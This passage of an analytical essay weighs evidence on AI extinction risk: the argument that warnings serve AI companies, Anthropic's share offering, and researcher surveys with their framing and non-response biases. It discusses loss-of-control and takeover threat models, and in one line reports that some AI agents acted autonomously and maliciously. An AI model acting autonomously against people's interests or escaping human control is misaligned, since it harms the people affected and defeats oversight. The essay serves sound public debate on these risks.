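- On those events, their expected scores under a standard logarithmic rule differ by roughly ε, so the difference across all events is roughly ε².
- Random variation in a forecaster's average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts.
- That variation is small enough to reveal a difference of ε² only when N is around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts.

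Someone could therefore overstate rare disasters ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

But aviation's record is less helpful for judging a new design. In RPI's *One Last Thing*, an engineer's first worry about commercial aviation is "we don't know what we don't know", meaning problems that haven't yet appeared in tests or service. The Boeing 737 Max had a new system that could push the plane's nose down, and Columbia University notes that Boeing left it out of the flight manual. Two 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had decades of data on earlier planes but still overestimated the safety of this one.

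The plane analogy fails if we treat the 10% as a measurement, but it works better as an argument about who should have to prove what. A passenger who learned that a plane had no safety record and no blueprint, and that its engineers' risk estimates differed by more than a factor of a thousand, would not feel better about boarding. Harari and colleagues make the same point about medicines, which companies must test before selling.

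The Wright brothers example does limit how much caution we can demand, since it would have been unreasonable to ground them in 1903 over the dangers of jumbo jets that nobody was close to building. How far the same argument helps AI developers depends on how close they are to building a dangerous system. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but also that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. The Boeing analogy in Axios allows for the difference between current and future systems, because it is about future aircraft that the company doesn't yet know how to make safe. In that case, a regulator could let today's planes keep flying and refuse to approve the new one until Boeing had shown that it was safe.

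## The view that extinction warnings serve AI companies

Companies that sell a dangerous product usually downplay the danger. The heads of several AI companies have instead told the public that their product might kill everyone, and some critics think they do so because it benefits their companies. If the critics are right, the warnings deserve less weight than they would if they went against the companies' interests.

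Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making, traces the usual strategy to a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Executives of several American cigarette companies met there because they worried that scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to call for more research and argue that the evidence so far was too weak to justify regulation, rather than dispute the findings directly. Other industries copied them. As recently as March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

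According to Kayser-Bril, when people bring up discrimination or deepfakes, AI executives point to a catastrophe that might come later. He remarks that even the nuclear energy industry never tried this, and always played down either the chance of a reactor disaster or its size.

Like people who take the warnings at face value, Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies talk about their product as no earlier industry did, but he disagrees with them about why. Part of the reason may be legal. A cigarette company that admitted its product caused cancer would have invited lawsuits from customers with cancer, but nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. AI companies can be much more guarded about risks that regulators could act on now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged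 that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks.

A related complaint is that these warnings are "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism accepts a company's boasts about its technology but treats them as bad news. Richard Seymour applies the term to Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that both men believe what they say, but he objects that their warnings make AI seem to deserve a huge share of society's resources.

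These critics point to different benefits for AI companies. The warnings might advertise how powerful the product is, help big companies get the regulation they want, or draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Each of these effects would leave different evidence.

### Advertising the product's power

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch*, summarizes the advertising theory as "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

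Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and reports themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If companies were using the danger to sell AI, we would expect their advertisements to mention it. We would also expect the companies with the most AI to sell to warn the most about extinction, and mostly they do not. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm who had said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence.

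Most of the other executives dismissed the idea or avoided it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, although his chief technology officer signed that year's statement on extinction risk. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation when an interviewer asked about extinction, but didn't answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he named losing control of the technology as a possible downside.

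Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the hardest case to reconcile with the advertising theory, because his company's growth shows that a business can sell a great deal of AI without frightening people. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use for training, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Over that period, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

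The founders who did warn about extinction tended to soften their language as their companies grew. If fear were good for sales, they should have talked about it more once they had something to sell. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. Dario Amodei also published a long essay in 2024, about how well things could go with AI.

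The same history also fits a more cynical reading. OpenAI began as a safety project, and early warnings may have helped it attract money and recruits when it had no product. Altman could then have dropped the warnings once reassurance became more profitable. Seymour, citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, said at the time that "Climate change is bad, but it's not going to kill everyone", whereas AI could. A founder who wanted Musk's money had good reason to express the same fear. Fear could therefore help a young AI company raise money, at least from people who were already afraid. This doesn't show that Altman was insincere, since someone who really was afraid would have said the same things to Musk.

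Self-interest explains Amodei's warnings less well. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in technology then and nothing to advertise. He also didn't keep softening his position. In September 2026, weeks before his company sold shares to the public, he published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for the industry to slow down.

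Serazio also makes a weaker claim, that the warnings sell AI by accident. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the warnings produce another round of hype as a by-product, though he is sure that the people giving them are sincere. They may be right, but the size of the effect is unknown. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, and Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction.

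### Shaping regulation

The most popular version of the theory, according to Alexander, is that if AI is dangerous enough, governments might let only a few large, trusted companies build it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made this argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day of the 2023 statement. They wrote that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power", and compared these leaders to people who want to profit from selling fire and also be trusted as firefighters.

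Companies might want strict laws that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, in which case we would expect them to lobby for such laws. Or they might want to write the rules themselves and keep them voluntary, in which case we would expect them to warn about the danger in general terms and then fight specific laws.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction risk a year earlier. We would expect companies that prefer voluntary rules to oppose such a bill. Their opposition is weaker evidence about whether they want laws that hurt small rivals, since a bill aimed at the largest models would not have given them that advantage.

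Evidence from before the boom suggests that executives expected the warnings to cause them trouble. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Alexander quotes a similar episode from OpenAI, where Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, in 2017. Hedley suggested that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "How do we win?" Brockman doesn't seem to have seen safety cooperation as a way to gain market power.

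The theory looks stronger in 2026 because a slowdown that every developer had to join would protect the companies already ahead, including Amodei's. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it. Karpf expects AI developers to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient. Both objections can hold even if the fear is sincere, since a frightened executive can still propose rules that happen to suit the company, perhaps without noticing.

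Still, companies can't control how lawmakers respond to a warning. After Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would block the plans of any company trying to build it.

### Diverting attention from present harms

Kayser-Bril's main charge is that extinction warnings are a distraction. He points out that official documents on AI risk, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, didn't mention the collapse of society. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with already documented harms. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the statement on extinction risk, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that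 AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The timing is suggestive, but von der Leyen could have had other reasons to weaken the Act, such as helping European companies compete. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they had a secret plan.

Others have made the charge without blaming the companies alone. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes and examines that line. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) blames the press for a misdirection that hides how badly American regulators now function.

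If talk of extinction distracts people, those who hear it should worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

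The extinction stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought those harms were more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did, which suggests the stories distracted them from those harms. In the third experiment, which was larger, readers' ratings were 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

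*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, points out that the study's experiments measured what people felt just after reading some headlines. It adds that extinction could still crowd out other subjects in a legislature with limited time or a foundation with a limited budget, even if voters care about both.

California's record in 2024 suggests that warnings about extinction do little to crowd out action on AI's current harms. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction theory predicts. Swoboda and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that the theory is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling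 for a pause in AI development, so their side of the argument also has interests.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 is a possible test of whether warnings help a company. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), about 80 of the 261 main pages in an early version covered risks of all kinds, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, writes that no other company in modern history had given investors such an extreme warning.

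But the document is a poor example of advertising. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, and a company that left out a danger its own staff had described in public would risk a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the whole text and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly. He thinks Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. If Anthropic thought that fear of extinction attracted investors, it had good reason to emphasize the danger in this document.

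Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warning in its prospectus. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, though by late November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

These prices don't show whether investors believed the warning. If AI kills everyone, shares in Anthropic will be worthless, but so will government bonds, cash and shares in Coca-Cola. An investor who fears extinction therefore can't avoid the loss by buying something else, and has no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic. However, the chance that fear leads to a ban, strict regulation or lost customers should lower the price.

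Anthropic evidently saw that chance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Its warnings also won it little goodwill from other people worried about AI. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI on their own. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes AI founders as baffled that the public believed them.

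### Different people, different interests

People who warn of extinction have different interests, which the phrase "AI companies" obscures. Executives have the most to gain, because they hold large stakes and negotiate with governments, so their warnings and reassurances both deserve the most suspicion. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

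Safety staff can gain from fear of AI even if their company as a whole loses. The Straits Times reported that safety work got roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026 that the company sampled. People who want that share to grow benefit when their bosses and the public are afraid. Their careers also depend on the danger being real, or at least on others thinking so. But some have risked their own money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares.

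Engineers who build and sell AI products have little to gain from fear of extinction. They often own company shares, and a slowdown would hurt their work without bringing them a bigger budget. Most academics have no shares to protect, although alarm may bring some of them grants and attention. If the warnings were mainly a corporate strategy, academics should be much less worried than people in industry, but in surveys the two groups are about equally worried.

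Karpf attributes the warnings to a subculture rather than to profit. He thinks nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the same online movement, whose members have talked each other into extreme beliefs. That would explain why people keep warning even when doing so hurts their own interests. It would also mean that their warnings are far from independent of one another.

The evidence fits some versions of the self-interest theory much better than others. Early warnings probably helped OpenAI win support, and leading companies seem to prefer general warnings to specific laws. The claim that companies invented the danger to sell products fits the evidence poorly, given what most technology executives say and how long Amodei has been worried. The warnings may still distract legislators, but the experiments found no consistent sign that they distract the public.

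Even a purely self-serving warning can be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from warning people about house fires, which do happen. If an executive would warn about extinction whether or not the danger was real, the warning should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the risk.

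## How many AI researchers expect extinction, and how firm the numbers are

Very few AI researchers think that AI will probably wipe out humanity, but when asked for a percentage, more than half put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or more. Most of the evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Respondents answer anonymously, so they can't use their answers to promote a company, as an executive can with a public warning. Still, the numbers are much less reliable than headlines suggest.

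### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions hardly changed across the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2016 and 2022, the team invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors, and about 17% (738 people) replied. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2016.

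For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459, offered everyone $50 and got 2,778 responses. AI Impacts has also published the 2024 results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the 2023 round is still the largest of the four.

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. In one, they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was chosen at random for each person from three questions about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

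| What respondents put a probability on | Answers in 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median and mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 5% and 14% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |
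| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When asked about extinction or disempowerment, 41% to 51% did, depending on the version of the question.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. Only one in ten of all respondents gave it 25% or more, so at most one in ten considered it more likely than not. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many AI researchers seem to be hopeful about AI and to think the public's fears come largely from misunderstanding, yet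 still give disaster at least a 5% chance.

According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% also covers disempowerment, and AI Impacts says in its FAQ that nobody knows how much of it is for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance. The typical estimate for extinction alone could therefore be well below 5%.

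### Why the mean is three times the median

People who want to play down the survey tend to quote the median of 5%, and people who want to play it up can quote the mean of 16%. Both describe the same answers. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 80%

The median, the middle of the list, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 16%. Half of that total comes from the one person who answered 80%. If that person had answered 30%, the mean would have dropped to 11% and the median would still have been 5%. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, which is also close to the real result.

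The median, 5%, is the better guide to what an ordinary AI researcher thinks. The mean, 16%, makes more sense for someone who doesn't know which researchers are right and wants to weight them equally, because the few who are very worried might be correct. Both figures are defensible summaries of researchers' views, but neither is complete without the other.

The median answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. One might expect the risk estimate to change too, since an earlier date leaves less time to make the technology safe. Perhaps researchers have a settled view of the danger that doesn't depend on timing. Or perhaps people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out, in which case we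 shouldn't read much into the difference between 5% and 2%.

### How the wording changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. The 2023 survey contains an example. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the median estimate was 10% among people asked about loss of control, and 5% among those asked the broader question.

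The means also differ, by about three percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and the gap in 2022 went in the same direction. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. A specific story about losing control probably makes a disaster easier to picture, and some respondents may have taken the question to mean "if we do lose control, how likely is extinction?"

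On the question about long-run outcomes, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of only 9%, compared with 16% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. The first figure ought to be at least as high as the second, because an "extremely bad" outcome should cover extinction and more. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them neutral or better, which may have led them to assign less to the worst one.

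Answers about timing varied even more with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better. These are nearly the same event, but the combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The forecast for tasks was 17 years away when respondents gave a year for a fixed probability, and 34 years away when they gave a probability for a fixed year.

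The researchers have also missed badly on at least one forecast. In late 2023 they thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. We therefore shouldn't treat the researchers as good forecasters of their own field, although their error about mathematics doesn't mean that they are too calm about extinction.

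#### The one-in-X experiment

The most extreme framing effect comes from outside the AI Impacts surveys. In an experiment with college graduates, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) gave some participants examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

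If AI researchers are like those graduates, the 5% is mostly an effect of the answer box, but Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in the AI Impacts FAQ. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many others answered 10% or 50%, which would be odd answers from people trying to express a tiny chance. Grace knows of no other experiment that has found the effect, and she adds that even if it is real, the lower answers may not be more accurate.

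Grace's point about whole numbers is convincing on rounding, but rounding may not be the problem. An empty percentage box suggests numbers between 1 and 100, while an example about lightning suggests numbers in the hundreds of thousands, and someone without a firm opinion could follow either hint. Grace's best evidence against this is that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and so must have come across other rare dangers, don't give lower numbers. In 2023 their median was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought about it little. This is not decisive, because worry may be why they thought about it so much, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

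The next step is to try the lightning version on AI researchers, because the format of their estimates complicates comparisons with other industries. Engineers usually state the risks of bridges and refineries as one in so many thousand, while AI researchers state theirs as a percentage. Some of the gap between a researcher's 5% and a bridge engineer's 1 in 100,000 could come from the format, though probably not all of it, since the bridge figure is also based on a record of real bridges.

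### Who chose to answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would overstate how worried the field is, a problem called non-response bias. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, Paul Christiano calculated that if researchers who worry about the risk were three times as likely to answer, the 40% or so who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster would represent only about 20% of the field.

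Suppose 180 of 1,000 researchers would put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If a third of them answer the survey (60 people) and a ninth of the other 820 do (about 91), the response rate is 15%, as in the real survey. But 40% of respondents are worried, compared with 18% of all the researchers, and no one can tell from the totals that worried researchers were more likely to answer.

If we apply the same correction to the ten invented answers above, counting each of the four highest as a third of an answer, the mean drops from 16% to about 9% and the median from 5% to 3%. A bias this strong would change the results a lot, but the typical estimate would still be far higher than most people would presumably expect from a plastics chemist.

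AI Impacts doubts that the bias was anywhere near this strong. It invited people to take a survey about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk in the invitation. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages before having to answer something, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out, and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

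The invitation named the organizers and linked to earlier surveys, so a recipient who looked into them could have guessed the survey's subject. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Her strongest evidence against selection bias is the 5% median among people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI.

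Some researchers refuse to take part because they dislike the subject. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined for their reasons, and two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One of the two worried that long-term risks draw attention from other problems. Suppose that a tenth of all non-respondents in 2023, or about 8.5% of everyone invited, stayed away because they think extinction from AI is nonsense. If we count each of them as a zero and assume everyone else invited would have answered as the respondents did, the median stays at 5%, because the answer now at about the 45th percentile is also 5%. Such people could lower the mean and the share of worried researchers, but they would have to be much more common than this to change the median.

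Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey thus underrepresents senior scientists at big companies, who are probably the people the public imagines when it hears "AI researchers". This may not matter much for the headline number, since academics and industry researchers gave the same median. Women were also less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People in Asia were slightly less likely to respond too. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, of 10%, so a sample balanced by region might have had a slightly higher median.

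Margaret Mitchell's complaint that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences is harder to answer. Opinions barely changed when AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six, which suggests that the choice of venue matters less than one might think. But all six publish mainly technical work. People who study how AI affects society might well answer differently, and might also object to the questions.

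### What researchers name when nobody mentions extinction

The University College London (UCL) survey's central question was open-ended, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the survey did not ask for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and kept the survey open for a month in the summer of 2024. They used 4,260 responses from researchers working in 92 countries.

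The team read 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or roughly 125 people. Some related worries were counted separately, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives a total of at most about 10%, because some answers may be in more than one category.

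This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can think there is a real chance of extinction and still worry more about fake news. When the AI Impacts respondents rated eleven scenarios, the spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two groups of researchers seem to agree about what is most worrying, but one survey also included a question about extinction, which is less likely and much worse.

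The UCL question measures what comes to mind first, while the AI Impacts questions measure what people say about an idea once they are asked about it. UCL respondents could name only one worry, so it is wrong to conclude that only the 3% who named extinction worry about it. It is also wrong to conclude from the 5% chance of extinction in the AI Impacts results that most AI researchers worry about it a great deal, since so few bring it up.

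The two teams have criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and then obscures their uncertainty by reporting a number. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and threw out a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analyzed equal 4.3% of the people invited. UCL also offered no payment, so its respondents may have been unusually keen to share their opinions about AI, whatever those were.

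I think the UCL team reads a little too much into its open question when it concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team didn't define the term, so we can't be sure what respondents were agreeing to, but AI with that range of abilities would not be a very normal technology. Responsible AI UK is more careful, presenting the answers as insight into how researchers currently see the risks and not as predictions.

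The open question is probably the better one to use for a comparison with oil or plastics. A petroleum engineer might find a question about the probability of human extinction absurd, but could easily name their greatest worry about oil, such as spills, climate change or losing their job. By this measure AI researchers look far more like people in other fields than they do by the 5% figure, because their main worries are about how people will use the technology. There may still be a difference, since 3% of AI researchers volunteered human extinction as their chief worry, and it would be surprising if as many polymer chemists did so when asked about plastics.

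### Whether researchers want to slow down

Researchers' views on how fast AI should develop are another indication of how worried they are. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In the UCL survey the following summer, 40% said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible (Tech Brew, 2025), while 29% favored pushing ahead.

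AI researchers may since have become more cautious. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The large change from 35% may reflect the different questions as well as the rapid progress of the past three years. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, whereas this one was about frontier development, which means work on the most advanced systems and is done by only a few companies. A university researcher who studies medical imaging could easily want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without wanting the same for their own project.

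Wanting a slowdown also doesn't mean expecting extinction. Someone might want one because of lost jobs, deepfakes or the power of a few companies, all of which came up more often than existential risk in the UCL survey. Some researchers also see a risk of an extremely bad outcome without wanting a slowdown. In 2023, far more researchers gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance than wanted slower progress, perhaps because most of them thought a good outcome was more likely.

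### How much depends on whom you ask

In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, organizers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, answers to the closest question, which covered the next 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%.

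So changing who was asked multiplied the median by five. The summit's guests have spent much more time on the subject than most machine learning researchers, which could make their estimates better. But people who choose this work tend to be worried already, so the 25% doesn't describe AI experts in general.

Interviews have a similar limitation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities. Many in the field consider the automation of AI research its most urgent risk, but the researchers disagreed about whether AI could then improve itself at an explosive pace, and how soon. The interviewers chose people who worked at frontier companies or had published on self-improving AI. Choosing people this way is sensible for collecting good arguments, but it doesn't reliably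 show what share of the field believes them.

Researchers who know more about the arguments tend to be more worried, but it isn't clear that the knowledge causes the worry. In the survey where only 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the experts who were least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. Learning the arguments might persuade people, or people who already feel uneasy might go looking for the arguments. Nobody can tell which from a single survey. To find out, one would have to teach the ideas to a random group of researchers and see whether their estimates changed.

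In the same survey, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of them had not heard of one of the central arguments that AI could cause extinction. A person can be concerned about catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or engineered viruses without believing that AI will ever try to take over.

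## What experts on nuclear war, pandemics and climate say about extinction

Asking specialists in other dangers about extinction can help show whether AI researchers are unusually worried. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, asked specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). This is the project Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in which AI experts gave a much higher chance of extinction from AI than superforecasters did. The estimates for nuclear war and pandemics show whether experts and superforecasters are similarly divided in those fields.

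### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, whose strong records came from predicting events up to about two years ahead. The other 80 were experts recruited through advertisements, university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk. The organizers offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy.

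Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, explained its definitions to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team spent about six months on them because earlier estimates of AI risk had covered everything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. The team defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which today would be over 800 million people.

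Participants began by forecasting alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and after more debate everyone forecast again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on this process, far longer than people usually spend on a survey.

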